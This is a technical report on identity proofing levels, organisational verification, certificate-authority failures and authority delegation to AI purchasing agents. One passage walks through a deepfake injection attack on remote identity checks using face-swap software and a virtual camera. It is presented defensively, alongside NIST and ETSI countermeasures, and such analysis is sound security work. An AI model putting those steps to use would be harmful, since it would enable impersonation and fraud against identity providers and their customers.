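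For level high, the main route also requires the provider to confirm the applicant's photo or biometric evidence against an authoritative source and to compare at least one of her physical characteristics. If she has no such evidence, the provider can follow the procedure her country uses to issue it. The regulation doesn't specify whether she must appear in person, and it sets no error rates for comparing faces.

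*Electronic Signatures and Trust Infrastructures (ESI)* (TS 119 461, 2025), from the European standards body ETSI, is more detailed. It covers the identity checks behind services such as digital signature certificates. It divides these checks into five tasks, adding a first, in which the provider informs the applicant, and a last, in which the provider issues the result.

ETSI has two levels, Baseline and Extended. Both allow remote checks, but Extended restricts how a provider may carry them out. A video check in which an employee examines a printed passport without automated tools can reach only Baseline. If no employee attends a remote session, Extended also requires software to compare the applicant's face with the document.

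Level names can be misleading even within one standard. According to Armata (2022), Baseline was defined with a "high" level of confidence in the first edition, from 2021. In the 2025 edition, Baseline provides "substantial" confidence and only Extended provides "high" confidence. A supplier that reads "ETSI Baseline" in a contract should therefore check which edition it refers to.

### Why the levels do not match

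The table gives the main route to each level and leaves out the EU routes that reuse an earlier check.

| Level | Evidence | Place | Face or other biometric | Attacks it should resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IAL1 | One piece, fair or better | Remote or on site | Optional | Mass enrolment, invented people, use of leaked data |
| NIST IAL2 | One superior, two strong, or strong plus fair | Remote or on site | Optional | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery, theft and deception |
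| NIST IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | On site, attended | Required, and the provider keeps a sample | Also advanced forgery, theft and deception, and repudiation |
| EU low | Evidence the provider may assume to be genuine | Not specified | Not required | At login, attackers with "enhanced-basic" potential |
| EU substantial | Evidence checked or known to an authoritative source | Not specified | Not required | At login, attackers with "moderate" potential |
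| EU high | Photo or biometric evidence that an authoritative source confirms | Not specified | Required | At login, attackers with "high" potential |
| ETSI Baseline | Identity document, eID or digital signature | Remote or on site | Face comparison if the evidence is an identity document | Forged evidence and impersonation; laboratory test of defences against injected video at level "substantial" |
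| ETSI Extended | Same kinds, but a substantial eID needs an added check | Remote or on site | Same as Baseline, with stricter rules for remote checks | Same threats; laboratory test at level "high" |

The NIST and ETSI levels cover only the identity check. An EU level also covers how the provider issues the eID, how the director logs in with it and how the provider manages its systems. The eID must meet every requirement for a level, so one weak part lowers its overall level. The EU rows list the attackers that the login must withstand, so they don't correspond to the threats in the NIST rows.

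Suppose the director is at home and uses a phone app that reads her passport chip, records live video and compares her face with the photo on the chip. This check could meet IAL2 and ETSI Extended. It could also form part of an eID at level high, if an authoritative source confirms the passport and the eID is secure enough. It could not meet IAL3, because she did it at home.

Now suppose she goes to the provider's office, passes IAL3 and leaves with a key that malware could copy. An eID that used this key couldn't reach level high, which requires protection against duplication. So neither IAL3 nor "high" implies the other.

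EU rules from 2026, published on EUR-Lex, explicitly let people set up a European Digital Identity Wallet, an official identity app, using an eID at level substantial and extra remote steps that together meet level high. Separate EU rules, also on EUR-Lex, adapt parts of the ETSI standard for the checks behind qualified certificates. A provider that follows both sets of rules may still not meet NIST's IAL3.

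A supplier that accepts credentials from both systems should therefore list the features it needs, such as a chip check and a face comparison, instead of converting one system's label into the other's.

### Identity, authentication and federation

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) rate identity proofing, authentication and federation on separate scales, called IAL, AAL and FAL. Authentication checks whether a returning user is the person who enrolled. In federation, one organisation checks the user and passes the result to another in a signed statement called an assertion.

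| Assurance | Question | In the purchase | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (IAL) | Is she the person she claims to be? | The provider checks her passport and face | An impostor enrols in her name |
| Authentication (AAL) | Is this the person who enrolled? | She unlocks her key to sign P's delegation | Someone uses her unlocked laptop |
| Federation (FAL) | Can the supplier trust what the provider passes on? | The provider states that K0 is hers | Someone forges the statement |

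A service can need a high grade on one scale and a lower one on another. According to meeting notes from Kantara, an industry group that works on digital identity standards, a service that requires IAL3 and AAL3 doesn't necessarily require FAL3. An anonymous tip line might need strong authentication, so that nobody else can read the replies, but no identity proofing.

The Storm-0558 intrusion was a failure of federation. The group used a stolen key to forge Microsoft's login tokens, so checking the identities of the State Department's staff more carefully would not have prevented it.

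### A strong identity check with a badly protected key

The director's signature on P's delegation has the same weakness as a login. The supplier learns from the identity check who enrolled K0, but anyone who later obtains the private key can sign as the director.

Let p be the chance that an impostor enrols as the director and q the chance that someone steals or misuses her key. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

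```
risk = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
```

If p = 1% and q = 5% (invented figures), the risk is about 6.0%. If the director goes through IAL3, cutting p to 0.1%, the risk falls only to about 5.1% because her key is still the weakest part. If she instead keeps the weaker identity check but moves her key to a secure chip, cutting q to 0.5%, the risk falls to about 1.5%.

At assurance level high, the EU regulation requires the eID to resist duplication and tampering by attackers with high attack potential. Providers can meet this requirement with a chip that creates the key and never releases it, so a thief has to steal the card or phone and unlock it. Injected text remains a risk if an agent on the director's laptop can also request signatures from the chip. In that case, she should have to approve each delegation herself, on a screen that shows the amount and the recipient.

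The key is also vulnerable at enrolment. The director might pass the identity check on Monday and register K0 on Thursday. At IAL1 and IAL2, the provider may accept a continuation code, a long random code that links the two sessions. If she printed this code, anyone who finds the printout could try to register their own key. At IAL3, the provider has to compare a fresh biometric sample with the one it took on Monday.

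A provider that enrols people in person but replaces lost keys for anyone who can read their email is only as secure as the mailbox. The EU regulation requires a replacement to meet the same standard as the original identity check, or to rely on a valid eID of the same or a higher level.

### Synthetic faces and injected video

An impostor who doesn't have the director's key can try to enrol as her. If the identity check is remote, he can fake her face in two ways. In a presentation attack, he shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, he bypasses the camera and feeds a recorded or generated video directly into the software.

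The second method could work like this:

1. The fraudster gets a photo of the director's passport from a hacked travel agency and a video of her from a conference.
2. He trains face-swapping software, which places her face over his own and copies his movements.
3. He installs a virtual camera, a program that looks like a webcam to other software but plays whatever he chooses.
4. He starts an application with the provider and sends the altered video through the virtual camera.
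5. The provider's software compares the face in the video with the passport photo and finds a match.

More accurate face matching wouldn't stop him, because the face in the video looks like hers. Temoshok and colleagues say that comparing faces doesn't prevent these attacks, and that every type of remote proofing is vulnerable to them in some way. ANSSI and BSI, the French and German cybersecurity agencies, likewise say that video checks of faces and documents are potentially open to attacks, from unsophisticated to highly specialised ones.

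ETSI reports that impostors increasingly use synthetic content and that face-swapping can respond in real time to instructions to move or speak. An applicant turning her head on request is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be. ETSI also reports that detection tools are improving quickly, but it doesn't say whether detection or forgery is ahead.

NIST requires the provider to look for signs of a virtual camera or a tampered phone, and to analyse every image and video for traces of forgery. If an employee attends by video, the provider must also include random requests, such as asking the applicant to pass an object between her face and the camera. Temoshok and colleagues recommend authenticating the camera itself where possible. They add that detecting fakes and checking for a live person do not cover every case.

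A passport chip helps against a fraudster who has only a photo of the passport, because he can't use the photo to produce data signed by the issuing state. ETSI therefore allows a fully automated remote check with an identity document only if the document is digital, like the data in a passport chip. A fraudster who has the director's actual passport can let the provider read the chip and then inject images of her face into the video feed.

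IAL3 removes the easiest form of injection because the provider owns the camera, so a fraudster can't install a virtual camera on a kiosk without breaking into it. The provider's employees must also check the applicant's face or fingers for materials such as putty or glue.

### What the error limits allow

Temoshok and colleagues set numerical limits for some of these checks:

| Check | Required result |
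|---|---|
| Software matches a face to the wrong person | At most 1 in 10,000 comparisons |
| Software fails to match a genuine person | At most 1 in 100 comparisons |
| Remote biometric check accepts an impostor's presentation attack | Less than 7% |
| Automated optical check accepts a forged document | At most 10% of forgeries |
| Automated optical check rejects a genuine document | At most 10% of genuine documents |
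| Software misses injected or generated media | No limit, but the provider has to test and record it |

The limit of 1 in 10,000 sounds reassuring, but it concerns false matches between faces, not deliberate fakes. For a fraudster with a mask, the relevant limit is 7%. If he had a 7% chance each time and his attempts were independent, ten attempts would give him a 52% chance of getting through at least once:

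```
1 − (1 − 0.07)^10 ≈ 0.52
```

A mask that fails once will probably fail again, and the provider may notice repeated attempts. ETSI requires a limit on retries within one process, but a fraudster can try another provider. If the supplier accepts credentials from five providers, the fraudster needs to fool only the one with the weakest checks.

The NIST limit for forged documents matters most when the fraudster puts his own photo on the forgery, because the face comparison then gives no protection. A system that accepts one forgery in ten still meets the limit, which applies only to scans of physical documents, not to digital signatures in a chip. The provider also checks the details against reliable records, but they will match if he has copied the director's real ones. At IAL2, he would usually need a second piece of evidence in her name as well.

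The limits also allow many honest applicants to fail. If a provider rejected 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine faces, and these errors were independent, about 11 in 100 honest applicants would fail on the first try. Stricter settings would stop more fraudsters but turn away more people like the director. NIST therefore also requires that the face software perform no more than 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole.

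Providers should offer rejected applicants a trusted referee, a person who can consider other evidence. This helps people who have recently changed their name or lost their documents in a flood. Fraudsters can make the same claims, so the referee needs training in detecting forgery and deception, and the provider must record each decision.

These figures are requirements and don't measure how often fraud succeeds against services in use. NIST requires providers to publish their biometric test results. It also requires them to disclose how often their software misses forged media, but only to services that rely on them and only on request. A supplier that wants a provider's record against synthetic faces will therefore probably have to ask for it.

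Independent testing is also recent. ETSI requires an accredited laboratory to test each provider's defences against injected video before the end of 2026, and at least every two years after that. So in October 2026, a provider could still comply with the standard without this test.

None of the NIST levels covers a proofing employee who knowingly enrols an impostor, so even an IAL3 credential may result from collusion. Temoshok and colleagues class insider threats as attacks on infrastructure, which they leave to other security standards. ETSI recommends assigning manual document checks at random among the available employees, so that a fraudster can't choose an employee he has bribed.

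### Identities for software agents

P, S and Q can't have an identity assurance level. Temoshok and colleagues use the words "subject" and "person" only for human beings and explicitly exclude organisations, things and other "non-person entities". The EU regulation and the ETSI standard also cover organisations, which need a different procedure, but neither defines a check for a software agent.

The three proofing tasks wouldn't suit an agent. Resolution is meant to identify one unique individual, but a firm can start a hundred copies of P in a minute. No passport office or population register has a record of P, so the provider has no comparable evidence to validate, and P has no face to compare with a photo.

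Two other records can give the supplier some of the same information. The first is an attestation, a signed statement from the platform on which P runs. When P starts, a secure component of the computer measures the software and signs the result together with P's public key:

```
attestation = sign(platform key, [hash(software), K1, time])
```

The supplier can verify this signature with the platform's public key and compare the hash with that of a published version of the software. If both checks succeed, the supplier knows that K1 belongs to a copy of that program running on that platform, provided the platform is secure and the measurement covers everything that matters. If the hash leaves out P's instructions or the language model P calls over the internet, either could change without affecting the attestation. Even a complete measurement shows only which software is running, not whether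 it will act well on a given task.

The second record identifies P's operator, the person or firm responsible for running it. In the purchase, it might contain:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Agent's key | K1 |
| Software | Hash and version number |
| Operator | The firm |
| Responsible person | The director, checked at IAL2 on 3 March 2026 |
| Contact for problems | A monitored telephone number |

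The operator should sign this record, and the supplier should verify that signature like any other. The supplier then knows whom to call if P orders 400 drills, and whom to hold responsible for the bill. The record is useful only if the contact answers and the operator can stop the agent.

The IAL2 in this record applies to the director. An advertised "IAL2-verified agent" means at most that someone checked a person behind the agent, so the supplier should ask who that person is and whether they control it. The director's level doesn't pass to S or Q either. They may run on other firms' computers, so if the supplier wants to know more than their keys, it needs a separate attestation and operator record for each.

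## Verifying organisations and their right to grant authority

An identity provider can tell the supplier who the director is, but the supplier is selling to the firm. When a firm is the root issuer, the supplier needs three facts:

| Fact | Where the supplier can look | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The firm exists | A company register | The owners dissolve the firm |
| The director represents the firm | The register's list of directors, or the firm itself | She resigns, or the board dismisses her |
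| She may grant P €10,000 | The firm's articles, board minutes or approval system | The board lowers her limit |

Organisational proofing checks that a firm exists and often establishes who represents it. It rarely establishes what authority that representative may grant, because company registers seldom record internal spending limits.

### A real director who exceeds her limit

Suppose the firm's board requires two directors' signatures for any commitment above €5,000, and the director signs P's €10,000 delegation alone. She has no right to grant that amount by herself, even though the register includes the firm and lists her as a director, and K0 is her key. Each later delegation is still narrower than the one before, and Q's €480 order is within all of them.

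Whether Q's order has the firm's authority depends on the wording of the board's rule. If the rule caps what she can grant alone, the supplier can treat P's delegation as limited to €5,000. Q's order is within that limit, as are nine more like it, but an eleventh would bring the total to €5,280. If the rule makes an oversized grant void, she has delegated nothing and even the first order is unauthorised.

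In many legal systems, a company can't use an internal limit on authority to avoid paying a supplier that had no reason to know about the limit. The supplier usually loses this protection once it does know, so a supplier that asks for the board's rules has to be ready to apply them.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) argue in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* that neither authentication nor delegation is enough to show that a particular request is authorised. Permission may also depend on the resource, the circumstances, the time and the version of the policy that applies. For example, the director's grant could have been within her limit in September and above it in October, even though her signature was the same.

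### VeriSign and the false Microsoft employee

Web and software certificates offer the longest public record of issuers misidentifying organisations. On 29 and 30 January 2001, VeriSign, then a major certificate authority, issued two certificates for signing software to someone who falsely claimed to work for Microsoft. Both carried the name "Microsoft Corporation", according to Microsoft's *Erroneous VeriSign-Issued Digital Certificates Pose Spoofing Hazard* (2001).

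Looking Microsoft up in a register would not have exposed the fraud, because the company existed. VeriSign needed to establish that the applicant represented Microsoft, for instance by calling the company on a number from an independent source.

Windows still displayed a warning before it ran a program signed with either certificate. Even users who had chosen to trust Microsoft's software saw it, because Windows recorded trust by certificate, not by name. But the warning named Microsoft as the signer, and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security incidents, noted that users would have no obvious reason to doubt this.

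VeriSign discovered the mistake in an audit in March, according to IT World Canada's *VeriSign issues false Microsoft digital certificates*. It then put both certificates on its revocation list, but browsers couldn't find the list because VeriSign's software-signing certificates didn't include the list's address. Microsoft had to update every version of Windows since 1995 to store a copy of the list on the user's computer. The status field in P's mandate prevents this problem.

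### The DigiNotar breach

In 2011 an intruder got false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, without deceiving anyone there about his identity. He took over the servers that issued them. Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the report of the security company that investigated, reconstructs what happened:

- On 17 June the intruder broke into DigiNotar's web servers, and by 1 July he had reached the part of the network with the certificate servers.
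- On 10 July he issued his first false certificate.
- On 19 July DigiNotar detected the breach. It revoked the false certificates it knew about and by the end of the month believed it had contained the intrusion.
- On 28 August somebody published a false certificate for Google's websites that DigiNotar had not revoked.

By then, attackers had been using the Google certificate for weeks to intercept traffic. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This is only a rough guide to the number of people affected, since users can share an address or have more than one.

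Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but couldn't rule out more. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers, and somebody had tampered with the logs stored on them. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a secure hardware module, but the intruder could use any key that an employee had activated with a smartcard. DigiNotar had almost no records of when employees activated the keys.

A false certificate might have had the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, so nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers. As a result, honest customers also lost their certificates.

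*Operation Black Tulip*, by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar for not immediately telling its customers or the government about the attack that bankrupted the company.

DigiNotar was officially recognised as an issuer of qualified certificates, which had the legal force of a handwritten signature, but this recognition did not guarantee that its servers were secure. An issuer needs to keep its records where an intruder on the signing servers can't change them, such as in a public log.

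### Symantec's outside partners

Symantec bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010. It let several outside companies check applicants and have certificates issued in its name. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, a security researcher, found suspicious Symantec certificates in public logs, and Symantec traced many of them to a partner in South Korea.

Symantec at first identified 127 faulty certificates. In March 2017 Google's Chrome team said that at least 30,000 certificates, issued over several years, were in question and that Symantec had failed to supervise its partners. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only the 127 were faulty and that they had harmed no consumers.

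Symantec's figure counted the certificates it had found to be wrong, while Google's larger figure counted those that depended on partners whose checks Google no longer trusted. Google's figure matters more to anyone deciding whether to accept a certificate, because an unreliable check is no reason to trust the certificate's details, even if they happen to be correct.

Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing with version 70 in October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. The supplier in the purchase faces the same risk if a chamber of commerce signs a credential for the firm but pays a contractor to do the checking. The signature identifies only the chamber, so the supplier should also ask who did the checking and who audits them.

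### A second "Stripe, Inc"

In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky and got a certificate for it. The well-known payment company Stripe is registered in Delaware, and each US state keeps its own register, so both companies could use the name.

Carroll then bought an extended validation certificate, for which the certificate authority must verify that the organisation legally exists. Browsers at the time showed the organisation's name prominently in the address bar, and Apple's Safari hid the web address. A visitor could see "Stripe, Inc" and assume Carroll's site belonged to the payment company.

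Comodo, the certificate authority, had verified something true. Carroll's company existed, he represented it, and he could presumably commit its money. A supplier that checked all three facts would still have been dealing with the wrong firm. Carroll put the cost at $177 and less than an hour of his time, so a fraudster could recover the money with a single €480 order.

A registration number, together with the register it comes from, distinguishes the two companies. Carroll's certificate contained both, but browsers didn't show them in the address bar. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped showing company names there, and the Chrome team explained that the display did not protect users as intended. Instead of relying on a familiar name, the supplier's system can compare the number in a credential with the one on the customer's account, as long as somebody entered the right number.

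### EU rules for firms and their representatives

The European Commission's Regulation 2015/1502 defines assurance levels for the electronic identification of both people and organisations. A separate set of rules covers "binding", the link between a person's electronic identification and an organisation's. The table leaves out the routes that reuse an earlier check.

| Level | Evidence that the organisation exists | Binding of a person to it |
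|---|---|---|
| Low | Recognised evidence that appears valid; the provider may assume it is genuine | The person passed a check at level low or above, and the binding followed a nationally recognised procedure |
| Substantial | Evidence of name, legal form and any registration number; the provider checks that it is genuine, or that it exists according to a source the organisation must be listed in to operate in its sector | The person passed at substantial or high; an authoritative source records the binding, and the provider verifies it from such a source |
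| High | Evidence of name, legal form and a unique national identifier, which an authoritative source confirms | The person passed at high; the provider uses the organisation's unique identifier and information that uniquely identifies the person |

At every level, the provider must refuse an organisation, such as a dissolved company, if an authoritative source shows that its status prevents it from acting. The provider must also refuse a person, such as a disqualified director, if such a source shows that their status prevents them from acting for the organisation.

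These rules would have made the VeriSign fraud harder. At level substantial, an impostor can't get a binding just by claiming to be an employee, because the provider has to confirm the claim from an authoritative source. The rules wouldn't stop someone like Carroll, whose company is genuine, but at level high the evidence at least includes the number that distinguishes his company from the other one.

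A binding must be revocable, so the firm can end the link when the director leaves. She may also delegate its use while remaining accountable, but the regulation allows this only to another "natural person", so she can't pass her binding to P and has to authorise P in some other way. The levels also don't indicate how much she may spend. A binding at level high is good evidence that she acts for the firm, but the supplier still has to find out about the €5,000 rule.

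### From the foundation to the director

A Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a public code that identifies one organisation worldwide. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) manages the system under the oversight of public authorities from more than 50 jurisdictions. Two companies called "Stripe, Inc" would have different LEIs. But anybody can copy a public code, so a firm also needs a way to prove that an LEI is its own.

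The verifiable LEI (vLEI) does this with a chain of signed credentials:

```
GLEIF → accredited issuer → firm → named person in a role
```

GLEIF's *verifiable LEI (vLEI) Ecosystem Governance Framework* (2026) distinguishes accredited vLEI issuers from the organisations that register ordinary LEIs and validate the associated company data. GLEIF's *Qualified vLEI Issuer Identifier Governance Framework and vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires an issuer's representatives to pass an identity check before the issuer gets its identifiers.

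The last credential in the chain can be for an official role, such as chief financial officer, or for a role the firm defines for particular dealings. GLEIF's *Legal Entity Engagement Context Role vLEI Credential Framework* (2025) lets the firm issue the second kind itself. Each credential refers to the one above it, so the supplier can trace the chain from the director to GLEIF and needs only GLEIF's key as its trust anchor.

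GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) sets out how a firm gets its credential:

1. The issuer checks the identity of one representative and that person's authority to sign for the firm.
2. This representative appoints the people who will sign on the firm's behalf, preferably at least three.
3. The signatories pass an identity check at NIST's IAL2 or above, or present an accepted electronic ID, such as Singapore's SingPass or an EU one at level substantial or high.
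4. In a live video meeting, an employee of the issuer compares each signatory with their ID and sends a fresh challenge, which they sign with their private keys.
5. One employee of the issuer creates and signs the firm's credential, and a second approves and signs it.
6. The firm's signatories sign to accept it. If there are two or more, at least two have to sign.

Requiring two employees prevents a fraudster from getting a credential by bribing just one, and requiring two signatories limits what a single dishonest director can do. But the first representative appoints all the signatories, so an impostor who gets through step 1 can appoint accomplices. The framework doesn't specify what evidence of signing authority the issuer must see, even though this is the check VeriSign got wrong.

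Two other details weaken the identity check. The framework's link for IAL2 leads to the superseded third revision of the NIST guidelines, so "IAL2" on a vLEI may not refer to the current procedure. The framework also bans video filters and avatars in the meeting, but it doesn't require the issuer to test for an injected false face.

An issuer may hire another company to do the identity checks, much as Symantec did. GLEIF requires that the issuer's own employees be able to see the results and confirm that the contractor followed the rules. GLEIF also monitors issuers' logs for credentials they haven't reported.

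### Revocation and liability

The firm can have its credential revoked by sending the issuer a request signed by enough of its signatories. The issuer reports the revocation, and GLEIF updates the firm's public LEI page.

If GLEIF revokes an issuer's accreditation, that issuer's credentials expire after a 90-day grace period. This gives honest firms time to find another issuer, which DigiNotar's customers didn't have. But if GLEIF expelled the issuer for certifying impostors, the false credentials could also remain valid for up to 90 days unless somebody revoked them individually. A careful supplier would immediately stop relying on that issuer's credentials to accept new customers.

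GLEIF states that a valid credential doesn't mean the firm is honest, safe to deal with or compliant with the law. The framework does make the firm liable if its representatives misuse its credentials, which could help a supplier whose customer disowns an order. Courts would have to decide whether a supplier that never signed an agreement with GLEIF can enforce this liability.

A vLEI for the purchasing director's role establishes that she represents the firm, but not how much she may spend. The firm could define a role such as "may approve orders up to €5,000 alone", but its suppliers would have to agree on what that means, and the firm would have to replace the credential whenever the board changed the limit.

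### The vLEI and AI agents in 2026

GLEIF now promotes the vLEI for agents. In *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, GLEIF's chief executive, Kech (2026), argues that the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do. He thinks the missing piece is a way to prove at machine speed which organisation stands behind an agent and who authorised it.

GLEIF's September 2026 working paper, *Agentic AI in Payments*, proposes an Agent Mandate Credential to fill this gap. A person with a vLEI role would issue it to an agent. It would specify what the agent may do, with whom and for how long, and any transaction limits.

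In GLEIF's example, a chief financial officer authorises an agent to exchange currencies up to a limit. The agent sends its payment provider an instruction and the credentials for the firm, the officer's role and the mandate. The provider checks the chain, the revocation status and the limit before it pays. It keeps the account's login details itself, so a hijacked agent can't reveal them.

With such a mandate, the supplier could trace P's authority to a named officer of an identified firm. It is unclear how this would work for S and Q, because GLEIF hasn't decided whether one agent may delegate to another under a mandate or whether every agent needs its own credential. If every agent needs one, the director would have to authorise S and Q herself, which is difficult when agents choose their partners as they work.

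The mandate also has no defined data format yet, and payment providers have no standard interface for receiving it. GLEIF considers such an interface essential for wide use.

Even a finished mandate would leave out some information that matters when an agent places an order. Marija Vlajković of the World Bank, who contributed to the paper, distinguishes stable authority from changing policy. The director's role can go in a credential, but budgets and sanctions lists change too often. Some service has to check these when the agent acts, and GLEIF lists five candidates to run it: the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity network such as GLEIF's own, a payment startup, or the buyer. If the supplier ships against an invoice, the buyer is probably best placed, because it knows what its agents have already ordered.

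Related work is no further along. *AGTP-LEI* (Hood, 2026) proposes linking agents to firms through vLEI role credentials, but it is an Internet-Draft that expires on 30 December. Biometric Update's *GLEIF, BIS test vLEI as trust layer for cross-border open finance* describes a prototype for sharing financial data across borders, which GLEIF and the Bank for International Settlements tested with commercial banks. GLEIF mentions agents only as a possible further use. As of October 2026, the firm can therefore use a vLEI to prove its identity and the director's role, but the director has no standard vLEI mandate to give P.

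### "Provable Authority"

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, September 2026) deals directly with the spending limit. It proposes a system in which a firm keeps a versioned record of who may authorise what. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, an identity and payments company whose products the system would use.

The record lists each person's role, limits and period of authority, and whether a second approver is required. If the board lowers a director's limit, the firm adds a new version and keeps the old one for auditors. A delegation to an agent is a separate entry that refers to the version under which the director made it. That entry proves what she granted at the time, but the system checks the current version before it lets the agent use the grant.

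Suppose the firm's record includes the €5,000 rule. When the director tries to delegate €10,000 to P by herself, the system should refuse until a second director approves. If it does not, the supplier could still find the problem by checking her delegation against the record.

A payment goes through these steps:

1. The system writes the payer, payee, account, amount and other details in a fixed format and computes a hash of them.
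2. It checks who is asking, the current authority record, and evidence such as sanctions results.
3. It reserves the amount from the available limit.
4. If the payment needs human approval, each approver approves the same hash.
5. The system repeats its checks and issues a credential that works once, for this hash only.
6. The payment gateway recomputes the hash from the actual instruction, compares the two, and uses up the credential.

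The hash guards against a common fraud in which someone changes the recipient's bank account after a manager approves the invoice. The new account produces a different hash, so the old approval no longer applies. The reservation provides the running total that a delegation chain lacks.

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate the rules with a firm called Acme. Its finance director, Jane, may approve payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets an agent pay approved cloud-service vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month.

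| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Jane wires $60,000 to an established supplier | A second person has to approve |
| The agent pays a $3,800 invoice | The payment goes through without a human |
| The agent requests two $4,000 payments at once, with $5,000 left for the month | One succeeds and the other fails |
| The agent proposes paying a new vendor $50,000 | Jane and a second person have to approve |

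If Jane approves the $50,000, the agent's own limit stays at $5,000. Her approval covers that payment only.

The system can also work from a saved copy of the revocation status, provided the copy is recent enough:

```
age of the copy ≤ min(limit for this level of risk, limit in the firm's policy)
```

If the risk level allows 15 minutes and the firm's policy allows five, a ten-minute-old copy is too old and the system has to fetch a new one. High-risk payments, such as those to a new payee, always need a live check. Sanctions results and other evidence have their own time limits.

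### The evidence for "Provable Authority"

Blackburn and colleagues report no tests, attack results, speed measurements or figures from customers, and Acme is an invented company. They support the design with reasoning, technical standards, and ChainIT's own patents and product documents.

Several parts of the design have worked well elsewhere. Banks have long required two approvers for large payments, and EU payment rules tie a customer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. This makes the design plausible but doesn't show that the parts work together or that firms would keep their records up to date.

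The authors acknowledge that the system isn't fraud-proof and won't stop a properly authorised person who is deceived or colludes with others. It also can't correct false data from an official source or eliminate the risk from a breach of ChainIT's own systems. That risk resembles DigiNotar's, because a verifier would depend on ChainIT's signing keys and status service.

The design depends most on the first version of the record. In the example, Acme's "governing body" adopts it, but the paper doesn't explain how ChainIT would confirm that the people adopting it are that body. An impostor who passed as Acme's board could give himself a $100,000 limit, and every later check would enforce it.

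The example also omits chains like the one from P to S to Q. The record has a field for permission to delegate further, but Acme's agent does not have that permission. The controls apply where a payment leaves the firm, whereas the supplier ships the drill before anyone pays. The supplier would have to connect its own ordering system to the firm's authority record, and the paper describes connections only for payments.

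A trial could begin by comparing some firms' authority records with their board minutes. If the two often differ, the system would approve payments that the boards never allowed, however well its cryptography works.

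## Which assurance level a delegation needs

The supplier may get hundreds of orders a day, and it takes time to check the director's identity, the firm's existence and her right to spend its money. The supplier knows even less about the three agents below her. It therefore has to decide whom to check and how thoroughly.

None of the standards covered so far sets an assurance level for delegations. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4) come closest, but they don't explicitly address authentication between machines or access to APIs on a person's behalf. Applying their method to a delegation means reasoning by analogy, and no supplier has to accept the result.

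### Who needs identity proofing

Attenuation gives the supplier a reason to concentrate on the root issuer. The argument has four steps:

1. A delegation can only keep or narrow the scope it received, and the supplier refuses any chain that breaks this rule.
2. All the authority that reaches Q therefore comes from the director.
3. If the director's delegation is false, everything below it is worthless, even if P, S and Q are honest.
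4. If her delegation is genuine but S is dishonest, S can misuse at most €2,000, and the firm that gave it this authority normally has to pay.

The supplier should put most of its effort into verifying the director and the firm, because it loses its goods if the director is an impostor. If S is dishonest, the firm loses its own money, so the supplier should leave the firm to decide how far to trust S.

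Step 4 is the weakest. It assumes that somebody keeps a running total of what S delegates, and that the firm can't avoid paying by arguing that it never allowed S to appoint Q. The director can prevent that dispute by stating in her delegation that the firm will pay for orders from any agent appointed within the delegation's limits.

The argument covers only authority that the director can grant. Suppose the order includes a solvent that the supplier may sell only to licensed buyers. The director can't create a licence by delegating, so somebody has to attach a credential from the licensing authority. This credential adds a new fact to the chain, and attenuation doesn't protect against a false one. The supplier has to check who issued the licence and whether they had the right to issue it, as carefully as it checks the director.

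An intermediate agent such as S needs much less. It needs the bound key that P's delegation specifies and an accountable operator. For the operator, a company registration number and a phone number that someone answers are usually enough.

### Agents whose judgement the supplier relies on

Sometimes the supplier acts on what an agent reports as well as on its spending limit. In the splicing example, the supplier shipped R's orders without telephoning because a member of staff approved every repair. If R's operator skips the approval, the supplier loses that safeguard, even if R's spending limit is genuine. The operator is vouching for a fact, so the supplier should check the operator as it would check the licensing authority.

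Choosing an assurance level is harder for a hospital that lets an agent open a patient's record without consent in an emergency. The agent's scope already includes emergencies, so the scope check passes whether or not the emergency is real. Through identity proofing, the hospital knows which operator to hold responsible for a false report, but a verified operator may still run an agent that misjudges symptoms. The hospital also needs evidence that the agent's reports are reliable, or a nurse who confirms them.

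The argument is also weaker when the data is confidential. Suppose a patient lets her agent read her medical records, and the agent asks a second agent to summarise them. The second agent's permission is no wider than the first's, but if a data broker runs the second agent, the broker now has her medical history. The hospital should therefore identify the operator of any agent that will receive the data, as well as the patient who started the chain.

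The supplier can decide whether S needs more than a key and a contact by working out what it would lose if a criminal operated S. If the firm would still have to pay and nobody would see anything confidential, a key and a contact are enough.

### How NIST chooses a level

NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* describes a process in five steps. An organisation:

1. Describes its online service, the groups of users, and everyone whom a mistake could harm, including people who never use the service.
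2. Estimates the harm if an impostor got in as a member of each group.
3. Selects a starting level for each group.
4. Adjusts the level or adds other protections.
5. Monitors the results and improves the system.

In the second step, the organisation rates at least five kinds of harm: to its mission, to trust and reputation, to confidential information, to finances, and to life, health or the environment. A low rating means a limited effect, moderate means serious, and high means severe or catastrophic. NIST lets each organisation choose how to combine the ratings. It can take the highest or the average, but four low ratings could bring the average down even when a patient is in severe danger.

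The organisation then decides whether it needs identity proofing. It doesn't need proofing if the service can work without personal information, or if little harm would result from accepting what people say about themselves. Otherwise, it chooses IAL1 if the potential harm is low, IAL2 if it is moderate and IAL3 if it is high.

NIST also describes typical users at each level. Users at IAL1 can't commit fraud directly through the service, while those at IAL2 can, for instance by changing the account that receives a payment. Users at IAL3 include administrators and people with access to many highly sensitive records.

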